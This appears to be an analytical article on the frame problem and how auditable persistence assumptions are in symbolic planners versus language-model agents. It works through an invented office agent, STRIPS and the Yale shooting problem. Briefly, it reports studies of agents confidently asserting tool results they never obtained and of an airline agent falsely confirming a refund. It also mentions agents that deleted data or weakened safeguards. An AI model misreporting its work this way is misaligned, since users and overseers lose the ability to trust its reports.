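# Does replacing explicit frame axioms with learned defaults make AI systems harder to audit?

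## Frame axioms, learned defaults and what an audit has to establish

The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969, is the difficulty in artificial intelligence of describing what actions leave unchanged. A program that reasons in formal logic needs rules for the effects of its actions and also for their non-effects, such as that moving a box does not change its colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the narrow, technical version as the question of how to write formulae for what actions do without also writing a large number of formulae for the obvious things they don't do.

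Language models, and the agents companies build on them, are given almost none of these assumptions in writing. An agent that files documents, sends mail and books meetings has no list of what each action leaves unchanged. It relies on what it learned in training, and this mostly works. But somebody may have to vouch for the agent, and it is not obvious how an outsider would find out what it assumes if nobody wrote that down. No published study seems to have tested this directly by giving auditors one system with written assumptions and one with learned ones, then counting the mistakes they find in each. The evidence is indirect and comes from fields that use different words for the same things.

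### Why a logical description needs so many lines

A *fluent* is a property of the world that actions can change, such as which folder a file is in. An *effect axiom* is a written statement that an action changes a given fluent. A *frame axiom* is a written statement that an action leaves a given fluent unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia shows the need for frame axioms with two actions, painting and moving. One effect axiom gives an object its new colour after painting, and another gives it its new position after moving. Object A starts out red and in the house; someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Everybody would expect A to be blue and in the garden, but the two axioms imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that the move changed its colour. Two frame axioms solve this by stating that moving an object preserves its colour and painting it preserves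 its position. McCarthy and Hayes had the same problem when they tried to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation. They had to add the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the directory.

M actions and N fluents form M × N pairs, and each pair needs either an effect axiom or a frame axiom. Most actions change very few fluents, so nearly all of these axioms are frame axioms, which is why their number is usually given as "almost MN".

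Suppose an office agent looks after a quarterly report. It has six actions, and its designer tracks ten fluents: the nine in the table and the report's owner, which none of the actions changes.

| Action | Fluents it changes | Number of fluents it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the report | file name | 9 |
| Edit the report | text; date of last edit | 8 |
| Archive the report | folder; whether anyone can edit it; whether its public link works | 7 |
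| Share it with a colleague | list of colleagues with access | 9 |
| Email the client | date of last message to the client | 9 |
| Book a review | date of the review | 9 |
| Total | 9 effects | 51 non-effects |

So there are 60 action-fluent pairs, of which 9 are effects and 51 need frame axioms. The proportion that need frame axioms grows with size. An agent with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, where each action changes five fluents, would need 500 effect axioms and 99,500 frame axioms.

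The designer does not know about one entry in the table. The public link points at the report's old location, so archiving breaks it. The designer believes archiving changes only the folder and the editing rights, and therefore writes 8 effect axioms and 52 frame axioms. Of the frame axioms, 51 are true and one is false: "if the public link worked before archiving, it works afterwards".

Logicians today would not write out all 52 frame axioms. They want a general rule that an action leaves a fluent unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary, called the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because the rule has endless exceptions (moving an object into a pot of paint does change its colour) and in classical logic a new premise can never cancel an earlier conclusion. Successor state axioms and formal default reasoning avoid this difficulty, and the Stanford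 Encyclopedia considers the technical problem more or less solved. The shortened description is still written down, so anyone with the text and the rules of inference can expand it again and read off, for each pair of action and fluent, whether the system treats the fluent as unchanged.

### How a language model manages without the list

A language model is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the model predicts existing text well. Text almost never states frame axioms, such as that renaming a file leaves its author the same, but it relies on persistence throughout. A character who puts a letter in a drawer in chapter two finds it there in chapter five. Someone on a support forum renames a file in one message and keeps editing the same paragraphs in the next. To predict such continuations well, a model has to treat most things as staying the same. Later training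 on tasks with tools adjusts the same numbers further.

The outcome is a *learned default*, a persistence assumption that comes from training and that nobody has written down. A *persistence assumption*, written or learned, is a system's belief that something stays the same after an action or over time. "Belief" here is shorthand for whatever makes the system predict and act as if the thing had stayed the same. If the office agent archives the report and then emails the client the public link, it has probably acted on a learned default about links, even though its parameters contain no sentence about them.

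Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, explain why a model might acquire a default that is too broad. Suppose a subgroup of cases behaves differently from the rest of its group, but the training data contain no examples from that subgroup. A coarse rule that covers the whole group then fits the data as well as a refined rule that makes an exception for the subgroup. A learner biased towards the coarse rule will wrongly extend it to the subgroup. In the office, the group might be links to a file and the subgroup public links. Park and Choi tested a rule of modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, and their models often did extend the broad rule to the unseen subgroup. That task is quite different from managing files and folders, but the evidence is missing in the same way.

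The tools an agent calls could in principle make up for the missing list, but at present they declare very little. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, lets a tool's author attach four optional yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside a closed domain. Many tool servers ship without these hints, and software must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server. A tool with no hints counts as potentially destructive, which is cautious but doesn't show what the tool changes. A true read-only hint is equivalent to a whole row of frame axioms, because it means the action changes none of the ten fluents. However, all six of the office agent's actions change something, so the hint can't supply frame axioms for any of them. An author could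 honestly mark the archiving tool as modifying and non-destructive, and nothing in the hints would reveal the public link.

### What the agent believes and what it must leave alone

A *preservation requirement* is a demand that an agent leave something as it is. It concerns what the agent may do, whereas a persistence assumption concerns what the agent expects to happen. The two are easy to confuse because both are about things staying the same.

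Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, kept them apart in a planning program. They imagined a software agent that receives the order to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without a backup. The agent makes no mistake about what deletion does. It lacks an instruction to spare the files. Weld and Etzioni therefore added a constraint, *dont-disturb(C)*, where C is a condition such as "this file exists or there is a copy on tape". A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every step j and every object θ that one can put into C,

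$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta.$$

Here W₀ is the description of the world at the start and Wⱼ the description after step j. In words, every instance of C that held at the start must still hold after each step. Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares the action's effects with each constraint. If they conflict, it searches for a way to avoid the conflict, such as copying the file to tape first, and rejects the action if it finds none.

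But the planner computes the description Wⱼ from its model of what actions do, so a preservation requirement is only as reliable as the persistence assumptions behind it. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the model is right, meaning that effects are completely predictable and each action's entry lists every fluent the action changes. The office agent's model doesn't meet that assumption, because it has no entry for the effect of archiving on links. If the agent were given the constraint *dont-disturb(the public link works)*, the check would find no clash and the agent would archive the report, breaking the link even though the constraint was in force.

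Sometimes an agent does expect the link to break but archives the report anyway, because nobody told it that the link mattered. The client gets a dead link in both cases, but an agent that didn't expect the break needs better knowledge of archiving, while one that did needs a better instruction. Checking only the state of the files afterwards doesn't show which remedy is needed.

Persistence assumptions can lead to two kinds of error. A *missed change* occurs when a system treats something as unchanged although it has changed, as with the dead link in the email. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates its record of the cup's location, but not of the location of the spoon inside it. A *false change* occurs when a system treats something as changed although it has stayed the same. The office agent would make this error if, after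 renaming the report, it assumed the review date was lost and booked a second review.

An agent can easily reduce either error by making more of the other. If it never assumes that anything has persisted, it will never send a dead link, but it will constantly re-check things. If it answers "unchanged" to all 60 questions about the office, it is right 51 times, or 85 per cent of the time, but misses all nine changes. The designer's axioms get 59 of the 60 right, but their one error reaches the client. A single accuracy figure is therefore close to useless for this purpose, and an audit has to count the two errors separately.

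### Four tasks for an auditor

Most current definitions of auditability concern what an agent did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, and gives logging as the means. *Auditable Agents* (2026) divides a defensible verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, which component was responsible, and what protects the record from tampering. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adds that the policy, scope, records and decision rule must be settled before the check begins.

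An agent could pass an audit of that kind and still hold the false belief about links. The log shows a call to the archiving tool with the right file name, a reply that the call succeeded, and an email to the client. The agent had permission for both actions. The *Singapore Consensus* also asks developers to log reasoning traces, including rejected plans, and the assumption would appear in those if the agent had stated it. But people do not usually state what they take for granted, and there is no strong reason to expect a model that learned from their writing to do so.

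Auditability therefore needs a separate definition for assumptions. Here it means how far an outsider can list a system's persistence assumptions, check them, trace a failure to one of them, and correct it.

Listing means writing the assumptions down where someone can read them. The designer's 52 frame axioms are already such a list. With a language model, the auditor has to ask the 60 questions one at a time, and the answers may not match what the agent relies on when it works. Any list also depends on a vocabulary of fluents, and no vocabulary is complete. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by inventing the "fridgeon", which is any particle at a time when Fodor's fridge is on. Switching on the fridge therefore changes every particle in the universe. An audit can leave out such properties, but someone has to decide which ones to include. A written theory already has a vocabulary,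 but the auditor of a language model must supply one. Either vocabulary could omit public links. If the designer had never thought of them, the theory would have nine fluents and 54 pairs, and no line about links.

Checking the assumptions means comparing them with the world. The auditor archives a test report and takes a *state diff*, the full list of differences between the environment before and after. Six such runs, one per action, would settle all 60 pairs, provided the effects don't depend on circumstances. This work is the same whether the assumptions are written or learned. Reading the 52 axioms does not replace it, because the false one looks as reasonable as the others. The written list does give the auditor definite claims to compare with the state diff.

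Tracing starts from a complaint, such as a client's report of a dead link, and looks for the assumption at fault. A program that proved "the link works" used a finite set of axioms, so the auditor can follow the proof back to the false one. A learned agent leaves only a log, which fits several explanations. The agent may have assumed that links survive archiving, made no assumption about links, or expected the link to break and given that no weight.

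Correcting means changing the faulty assumption and nothing else. In the written theory, the designer deletes one frame axiom and adds one effect axiom, which brings the totals to the correct 51 and 9. A learned default is harder to correct this precisely. In the second stage of their experiment, Park and Choi gave the models contrary examples for the subgroup, along with repeats of the earlier ones. The models often failed to confine the revision to the subgroup and changed predictions that should have stayed the same. This happened when the researchers retrained all of a model's numbers, when they trained only a small add-on, and when they only put the examples into the prompt. Similarly, an agent taught that archiving breaks public links might also start to doubt that links survive renaming, so that it no longer misses a real change but predicts a false one.

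### A claim with two contrasts inside it

The worry about learned defaults rests on the claim that learned systems fail silently, whereas symbolic systems, which work from written rules, failed visibly. A *silent error* gives the operator no sign when it occurs, while a visible error does. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, distinguishes loud failures, which produce crashes, error codes and timeouts that set off alarms, from silent ones, in which the server reports normal operation and passes every health check but returns a wrong answer.

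Recent papers defend both halves of this contrast. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, describes systems that turn a manager's question into a database query. If a language model writes the query, a wrong total is worded as confidently as a right one. Wu instead has the model interpret the question and a fixed program do the calculation. The program can answer only a limited set of questions and declines any it cannot express, so the visible failure of older systems becomes a deliberate part of the design. Wu worked on such a system in industry for some years but publishes no accuracy figures from it, so the contrast rests on the design rather than on a count of errors. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), on legal decisions about hate speech, also calls symbolic systems auditable and neural ones opaque.

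There are at least some numbers for the half about learned systems. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), a survey of software engineers, 19 participants named silent failure as a challenge with learned models in production, more than named any other challenge. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that when a tool call went wrong, between 6 and 26 per cent of runs ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer the reservation is updated and the refund paid, while the database holds no record of either. This is a false change in the sense above, because the agent treats something as changed that has stayed the same. The other two papers concern silent failure in general, and an agent that invents a result after a failed call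 may not hold any mistaken belief about persistence.

The office example shows that the half of the claim about symbolic systems has exceptions. If the designer forgets a frame axiom, the program may be unable to prove something it needs, so it stops and the operator notices. But with a false frame axiom, the program proves that the link works, using only valid steps, and sends the email.

The claim also combines two distinctions that people seldom separate: whether an assumption is written down, and whether a person authored it or a system learned it. Hand-written frame axioms are written and authored, while a language model's defaults are unwritten and learned, so comparing them changes both things at once. But some assumptions are learned and written down, and others are authored and unwritten.

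An assumption can be learned from data and still be written out explicitly. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, discuss planning programs that learn their model of actions from data but express it in fluents. They warn that a person who receives a learned model may not know which fluents it contains or what they refer to, such as how small an object must be for the predicate *small* to apply, whereas a person who builds a model by hand has to think about the piece of the world it describes. They also see an advantage in that a learned model may have a much larger vocabulary than anyone would write, and so may represent side effects its users never considered. Given enough records from the file store, such a model could well include the correct version of the line about archiving and public links that the office designer got wrong. Saisubramanian,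 Zilberstein and Kamar, however, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, regard gaps as inevitable in any model of a complex setting, whether it was made by hand or learned.

A programmer can also build an assumption into a program without stating it, and historically this was common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most symbolic AI programs handled the computational side of the frame problem with a "sleeping dog" strategy, in which the program updated the entries for what an action had changed and left the rest of its data as it was. The teapot stayed where it was because of how the programmer had built the update, and no line of the program stated that it would. An auditor of such a program would have had source code to study, which is more than an auditor of a language model has, but no list of 52 sentences to check.

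If the assumptions are hard to audit because they are unwritten, writing them down again should help, even if a machine does the writing. If the problem is instead that they are learned, a written list helps only as far as the agent's behaviour follows it. An agent can have a correct sentence about public links in its instructions and still act on the old default.

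## What logic proves about omitted axioms

The office designer wrote a false frame axiom, that public links survive archiving. If the designer had only left out an axiom instead, what the operator noticed would depend on how the formalism handles omissions. Some formalisms leave open whether anything changed, while others treat the omission as a statement that nothing did.

The situation calculus, the usual notation for working this out, describes actions in ordinary logic. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A fluent takes a situation as an argument, so LinkWorks(S₀) means that the public link works at the start, and LinkWorks(do(archive, S₀)) means that it works after someone archives the report. Assume the office program emails the link only if it can prove from its axioms that the link works.

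### Why a missing frame axiom stops the program

Take away one true frame axiom, the one about links and renaming, and keep all the others:

$$\text{LinkWorks}(s) \rightarrow \text{LinkWorks}(do(\text{rename}, s)).$$

The agent renames the report and then tries to prove that the link works. In classical logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every world that satisfies the axioms. The remaining axioms allow both a file store where renaming breaks links and an otherwise identical one where it doesn't, so the agent can prove neither that the link works nor that it is dead. It therefore does not send the email, and someone eventually asks why.

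The same thing happens with archiving if the designer is unsure whether it affects links and writes neither an effect axiom nor a frame axiom for that pair. The program then can't prove whether archiving changes links, so it draws no conclusion.

This safety is limited because the program stalls only when a task depends on the missing axiom, so a gap can go unnoticed for years. The program must also distinguish unproved statements from false ones, and many logic programs treat any statement they fail to prove as false. After the renaming, such a program would wrongly infer that the link is dead and might create a replacement, with no sign to the operator that anything had gone wrong.

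A frame axiom can also omit a condition. In an example from *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Brachman and Levesque, 2003), dropping an object x leaves an unbroken object y unbroken if y is a different object or is not fragile. Without this condition, the axiom is false for fragile objects, and the program will prove that a dropped vase is intact.

### How STRIPS turned a missing line into a claim

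Few people wanted to write frame axioms by the hundred. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson presented in 1971, did without them. De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, summarise what later authors call the STRIPS assumption: a database of simple facts represents the state of the world, and each action is an operator that adds or removes just what changes. (The frame clauses in program specifications, which list what a procedure may modify, rest on a similar idea.) The program computes the next state as

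$$\text{new state} = (\text{old state} \setminus \text{delete list}) \cup \text{add list}.$$

Before archiving, the office database contains three relevant facts: the report is in the Current folder, people can edit it, and its public link works. The designer's archiving operator deletes the first two and adds the fact that the report is in the Archive folder. The database still contains the fact that the link works, so the agent looks this up and sends the email.

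This designer has made the same omission as the cautious designer who wrote neither axiom for archiving and links. The cautious designer's program stopped, but this one misses the change and carries on with a wrong belief, without signalling an error.

### Successor state axioms and the completeness assumption

STRIPS is a procedure on a database. A designer who wants the same conciseness in logic can use Reiter's (1991) solution in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, which gives each fluent a single *successor state axiom*. Brachman and Levesque derive this axiom from the effect axioms.

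Take any fluent F. Collect every condition under which an action makes F true and call the result γ⁺(a, s). Collect every condition under which an action makes F false and call that γ⁻(a, s). All the effect axioms for F then fit into two lines:

$$\gamma^+(a,s) \rightarrow F(do(a,s)) \qquad\qquad \gamma^-(a,s) \rightarrow \neg F(do(a,s))$$

These lines leave open what happens to F in all other cases. To close the gap, the designer assumes that the collected conditions are complete, so that F never changes in any other way:

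$$\neg F(s) \wedge F(do(a,s)) \rightarrow \gamma^+(a,s) \qquad\qquad F(s) \wedge \neg F(do(a,s)) \rightarrow \gamma^-(a,s)$$

In words, if F has become true, something on the list of causes made it true, and if F has become false, something on the other list made it false. Logicians call these *explanation closure axioms*. They are frame axioms in disguise. The one on the right is equivalent to the statement that if F holds and γ⁻ does not, F still holds after the action, and this covers every action at once. The four lines together are equivalent to

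$$F(do(a,s)) \equiv \gamma^+(a,s) \vee \bigl(F(s) \wedge \neg\gamma^-(a,s)\bigr).$$

So a fluent F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or F was already true and the action did not make it false. This equivalence also assumes that no action makes the same fluent both true and false, and that actions with different names are different actions.

In the textbook's worked example, an object is broken after an action in exactly three cases: the action was dropping it and it is fragile, the action was a bomb exploding nearby, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. Making a phone call is not dropping, exploding or repairing anything, so it doesn't change whether an object is broken, even though no axiom mentions phone calls.

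The office needs ten such axioms, one per fluent, in place of its 60 effect and frame axioms. None of the six actions creates a public link, so γ⁺ is empty for that fluent. The correct axiom and the designer's axiom are

$$\text{correct:}\quad \text{LinkWorks}(do(a,s)) \equiv \text{LinkWorks}(s) \wedge a \neq \text{archive}$$

$$\text{designer's:}\quad \text{LinkWorks}(do(a,s)) \equiv \text{LinkWorks}(s).$$

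When a is "archive" and s is S₀, the designer's axiom implies that the link works after archiving, because it works in S₀. The proof takes one step and is valid. The designer never wrote that links survive archiving. That conclusion follows from the equivalence sign, which turns a list of known effects into a list of all effects.

Some omissions in this formalism cause a visible failure. Suppose the designer writes the correct axiom for links but forgets to state that renaming and archiving are different actions. After a renaming, the program must prove that "rename" is not "archive" before it can conclude that the link works, and it stops because it cannot prove this.

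A designer can write only the effect axioms by hand and have a mechanical procedure generate the frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque count this as an advantage because it prevents accidental omissions. It does prevent omitted frame axioms, but if the designer omits an effect axiom, the procedure treats the affected property as unchanged by the action.

The completeness assumption is not always true. Reiter's subtitle describes the method as "a simple solution (sometimes)", and De Giacomo and Levesque call the assumption strong and describe where it fails. A robot alone in a building can infer that a door it opened stays open until the robot closes it, but not if other people open and close doors unpredictably. A warning light can also come on without the robot doing anything. The office agent faces the same problem because it shares its file store with colleagues, who can change files.

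Their remedy is to add a condition, called a *guard*, to the axiom. The robot's axiom about doors then applies only if the robot is alone, and a separate axiom makes its door sensor authoritative whenever it stands in front of the door. If the guard does not hold, the axiom implies nothing, and the robot has to go and check the door. They also point out that a security robot that closes a door and later finds it open can infer that it is not alone. An office agent with such a guard would open the link before sending it, at least when colleagues have access to the folder. But the designer has to think of the guard, and a designer who had never considered links would probably not guard the axiom about them.

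Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, argues that the completeness assumption fails in realistically complex domains and even in some simple ones. If a robot goes to a box, it ends up next to the box, but it may also end up next to other things near the box, depending on its path. Nobody can list exactly when the robot comes to be next to a given object, but an author can still write that this happens *only if* the robot went to that object or to something near it. Schubert therefore keeps the effect axioms and the explanation closure axioms separate instead of merging them into equivalences.

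This lets the office designer state that an action might have an effect. Suppose the theory contains the closure axiom that a link stops working only if someone archives the report, and no effect axiom about links. After a renaming, the program proves that the link works. After archiving, it can prove neither that the link works nor that it is dead, so it stops and the operator finds out. A designer who suspects an effect can therefore make the program cautious about that action by adding one entry to the list of possible causes. But if archiving is missing from that list, the program proves that the link works even after the report is archived.

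### The Yale shooting problem

Instead of relying on complete lists, a designer might state the law of inertia itself as a default with exceptions. McCarthy proposed doing this with an *abnormality* predicate, AB(f, e, s), which means that event e, when it happens in situation s, stops fact f from being true. One general axiom says that every fact persists through every event unless the combination is abnormal. *Circumscription* then adds the assumption that nothing is abnormal except what the axioms force to be abnormal. More exactly, it takes the models of the theory, which are the complete courses of events that satisfy all the axioms, and keeps only the *minimal* ones. A model is minimal if no other model's set of abnormalities is a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

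Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested whether this gives the answers people expect. Both were then at Yale, and their example has four axioms:

1. A person is alive in S₀.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting is abnormal with respect to staying alive, and the person is dead afterwards.
4. Every fact persists through every event unless the combination is abnormal.

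Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots another person. Nothing in the axioms makes waiting abnormal, so the gun should stay loaded and the target should die.

At least one abnormality has to occur. The gun is loaded after the first event. If it is still loaded after the wait, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. If it is not, then by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal, because the gun stopped being loaded during it. Each of these possibilities gives a model with exactly one abnormality:

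| Model | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | the shot ends the person's being alive |
| Unintended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | the wait ends the gun's being loaded |

Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both models are minimal, and circumscription proves only that the person is alive or dead at the end of the story. Hanks and McDermott explain the odd model by building it backwards. They start at the end and assume that the shot is normal, so the person survives. The gun then cannot have been loaded at the time of the shot, so something must have happened to it during the wait. The intended model comes from making the same kind of assumption from the beginning forwards, and circumscription gives no reason to prefer one direction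 to the other.

The same puzzle arises without guns. Suppose the office file store makes a report read-only when it is archived, and saves a second copy whenever someone edits a read-only report. The agent archives the report, emails the client and then edits the report. The intended model ends with two copies. In the other minimal model, the report somehow becomes editable again when the agent emails the client, so there is only one copy.

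Hanks and McDermott got the same result with Reiter's earlier default logic, with McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, and after changing how they represented time. They published a revised version of the paper as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). The result matters for auditing because the theory is fully explicit and only four lines long. Anyone can read it, and each line looks right on its own. The problem appears only when somebody works out what the lines imply together.

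How the program uses the minimal models determines what an operator would see. If it accepts only what is true in all of them, it concludes that the person is "alive or dead", and the operator can see that this answer is useless. But Reiter had described default reasoning as choosing one coherent set of beliefs and reasoning within it until new information forces a revision. Hanks and McDermott thought this impractical because his logic offers no way to single out one such set. A program that did choose one could pick the set in which the gun is unloaded and report, with a valid derivation, that the person will survive.

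To fix the example, Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This *chronological minimality* rules out the odd model, where the exception comes during the wait, before the shot. Hanks and McDermott accept that it captures simple persistence, although they note that if several years passed before the shot, one might reasonably expect the gun to be unloaded. But they object that circumscription was supposed to be a general-purpose addition to logic that picks out the right conclusions. If each problem needs its own rule for choosing between models, that rule is the real theory of the reasoning, and someone has to justify it separately.

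Preferring late exceptions also goes wrong when an auditor reasons backwards. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003) notes that this preference avoids the Yale problem only as long as nobody adds premises about the future. A complaint is such a premise. Suppose the agent archives the report on Monday, emails the client on Tuesday and books a review on Wednesday, and on Thursday the client reports a dead link. The theory has no axiom about what breaks links, so some event that week must have been an exception. The rule puts exceptions as late as possible, which gives the auditor the definite but wrong answer that booking the review broke the link.

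Other formalisms handle the Yale example without defaults. Schubert lists everything that can make a loaded gun unloaded (firing it, unloading it, spinning the cylinder) and adds a complete record of what the agent did. The record contains no such action between the loading and the shot, so the gun stays loaded and the victim, a turkey in this version, dies. Successor state axioms give the same result. Both approaches remove the ambiguity because whoever writes the axioms claims to know all the causes, and that claim may be false in the way that broke the office link.

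Erik Sandewall collected about a dozen test problems for logics of action and, as Schubert recounts, reported in 1991 that most of the popular approaches failed on them. The problems were tiny, and the specialists who wrote them knew exactly which answers they wanted.

### Side effects and failed actions

Archiving breaks the link only because it moves the file the link points to. Logicians call such an indirect effect a *ramification*. The *ramification problem* is how to account for indirect effects without listing each one under every action that might cause it.

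One approach is to write down the general fact behind them. Suppose the designer, still unaware that archiving breaks links, adds a constraint that is true of the file store:

$$\text{LinkWorks}(s) \rightarrow \text{InFolder}(\text{Current}, s).$$

A public link works only while the report is in the Current folder. The designer's effect axioms already imply that archiving moves the report out of it. The formalisms now come apart:

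- A simple STRIPS program never consults the constraint. Its database contains both the new folder and the working link, and the email goes out as before.
- With the designer's successor state axioms, the theory becomes contradictory. The axiom for links implies that the link works after archiving, and the constraint implies that it does not. A consistency check would find this and lead the designer to the missing effect. Without a check the outcome is worse, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that the link works.
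- With the abnormality predicate, the theory gives the right answer. The constraint forces the link to be dead after archiving, so archiving must be abnormal with respect to the link, and the default gives way.

So defaults, which caused the trouble in the Yale example, help here because they let one general fact about links correct an omission that the designer never noticed. Procedures that compile constraints and effect axioms together can do the same for successor state axioms, but the designer has to run them.

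The *qualification problem* concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work. Archiving moves the report only if the server is running, the archive has space and nobody has locked the file, and anyone can add to this list. Schubert makes the same point about painting a wall, which can fail because the paint has dried out, the brush is the wrong size or another person gets in the way. He adds that logicians who distrust closure axioms rely on simple effect axioms without comment, even though effect axioms are just as fallible.

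If the designer omits the condition about locked files and a colleague has locked the report, the program proves that the report is in the archive when it is still in the Current folder. This is a false change, whereas omitting an effect leads to a missed change. The false change is easier to catch because the file store will usually return an error, which a program that reads the reply can compare with what it proved. When archiving succeeds but breaks a link, the file store returns no error.

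### What the operator sees

The table lists the cases. "Stops" assumes that the program acts only on what it can prove and that some task needs the missing information.

| Formalism | Item omitted | What follows from the theory | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame axioms | the frame axiom for links and renaming | nothing about the link after renaming | the program stops |
| Frame axioms | both possible axioms for links and archiving | nothing about the link after archiving | the program stops |
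| STRIPS | the link, from the delete list for archiving | the link works | nothing, until the client complains |
| Successor state axioms | archiving, from the causes of dead links | the link works | nothing, until the client complains |
| Successor state axioms with the constraint on links | archiving, from the causes of dead links | a contradiction | a warning if someone runs a consistency check |
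| Successor state axioms | the statement that renaming and archiving differ | nothing about the link after renaming | the program stops |
| Circumscription (Yale example) | a rule for choosing between minimal models | the person is alive or dead | no usable answer, or a wrong one if the program picks a model |
| Any that proves the effect of archiving | a condition for archiving to succeed | the report is in the archive | nothing, unless the program reads the error message |

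Omissions tend to be visible with ordinary frame axioms, but most symbolic programs did not use a full set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the sleeping-dog strategy as the usual practice, and this strategy generalizes the STRIPS convention. Symbolic AI researchers had replaced explicit frame axioms with defaults decades before large language models, and they accepted that their programs could miss changes silently.

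So a language model's learned defaults should be compared with what a designer would realistically use instead. For the office agent, that is six STRIPS operators or ten successor state axioms, rather than 52 frame axioms that someone would have written and read. With either formalism, a designer who didn't know about the public link would still have sent the client a dead link. This error is silent in any formalism that treats whatever is unlisted as unchanged, whether or not its defaults are learned.

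### What a written default still offers

The argument for the symbolic approach is that an auditor can read its defaults as text, unlike a language model's, and that this makes each of the auditor's tasks easier.

Substituting each of the six actions into each of the ten successor state axioms and simplifying produces a list of the designer's answers for all 60 pairs. The list includes the false answer, written out as a sentence that a colleague who knows about public links might catch. A program can also check a theory this small for consistency. It can test whether any action makes a fluent both true and false, and can find the contradiction with the constraint on links.

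Tracing works by *regression*, which rewrites a question about the end of a sequence of actions as a question about the beginning. To determine whether the link works after archiving and emailing, the program applies the axiom for links once per action. The question becomes whether the link works after archiving, and then whether it worked at the start. An auditor who knows the link is dead can check each step and see that, under the axiom, archiving doesn't break the link.

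McCarthy calls a formalism *elaboration tolerant* to the extent that people can conveniently modify a set of facts expressed in it to take account of new phenomena or changed circumstances. His test case is the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The standard computer version reduces each state to three numbers, the counts of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. Those numbers are enough to solve the original puzzle, but they are no use if someone adds that there is a bridge, or that the boat needs two oars and there is one on each bank.

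McCarthy wants to make such changes by adding sentences. To allow for a missionary who can walk on water, for instance, he would add that any group that can cross can also cross with the missionary. One could instead edit the existing rule about the boat's capacity to exclude the missionary from the count, but McCarthy dismisses this as "education by brain surgery" because it depends on knowing the exact form of the rule. He thinks adding sentences requires default reasoning, because a new sentence has to override conclusions people drew before it was added.

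By this standard, the abnormality theory is the easiest of the office theories to repair. The designer only has to add a sentence stating that archiving is abnormal with respect to public links and disables them. With the list of frame axioms, the designer also has to find and remove the false sentence. With the successor state axiom, the designer has to either edit the existing formula by hand or add an effect axiom and regenerate the formula.

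McCarthy admitted that he did not know how to write a situation calculus theory that would tolerate most of his roughly twenty variations on the puzzle. Even changing the number of missionaries from three to four still took what he called minor brain surgery. He thought natural language, together with human background knowledge, tolerates elaboration better than any logic he could offer. This favours language models, whose instructions can include an ordinary English sentence such as "archiving breaks public links". But someone has to test whether the agent's behaviour follows that sentence, whereas the designer of a logical theory can prove what an added sentence changes.

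McCarthy also wrote in the paper that with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals can cross but five and five cannot. According to a note added later, Joohyung Lee showed this to be wrong. Even the inventor of the field had misjudged what followed from a few lines, but because those lines were exact, someone else could settle the question.

But Lee was correcting a claim about the puzzle, and a puzzle is whatever its author stipulates, while the office theory is supposed to describe a real file store. A proof guarantees that its conclusion is true in every world where the axioms are true, but neither a proof nor a consistency check can show that the file store is one of those worlds. Some file stores do keep links alive when a file moves, and without the constraint on links, the designer's ten axioms could correctly describe one of them. The axioms are consistent even though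 they are wrong about this store.

Schubert accepts this for all axioms about the world, since only an omniscient reasoner could make them absolutely reliable. He recommends using axioms that are certain enough for practical purposes and revising them after surprises. If a wall he painted blue dries green, he will correct his axiom about the effects of painting, but if it turns red because a prankster repainted it while his back was turned, he will correct his record of who did what. The office designer faces the same choice when the client complains, since a colleague may have switched the link off by hand. Archiving a test report and taking a state diff would settle whether the axiom was at fault.

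## Case reports from rule-based systems and from AI agents in use

The office designer and the Yale puzzle are invented, but there are also records of faults in rule-based systems built for real work. ONCOCIN advised doctors on cancer treatment, R1 (later called XCON) worked out how to assemble computers, and the Remote Agent controlled a spacecraft for a few days in 1999. We can compare these faults with public accounts of AI agents that deleted data or weakened safeguards. The questions for each case are what somebody assumed, how the failure was discovered, how long that took, and whether anyone could trace it to one assumption and correct it.

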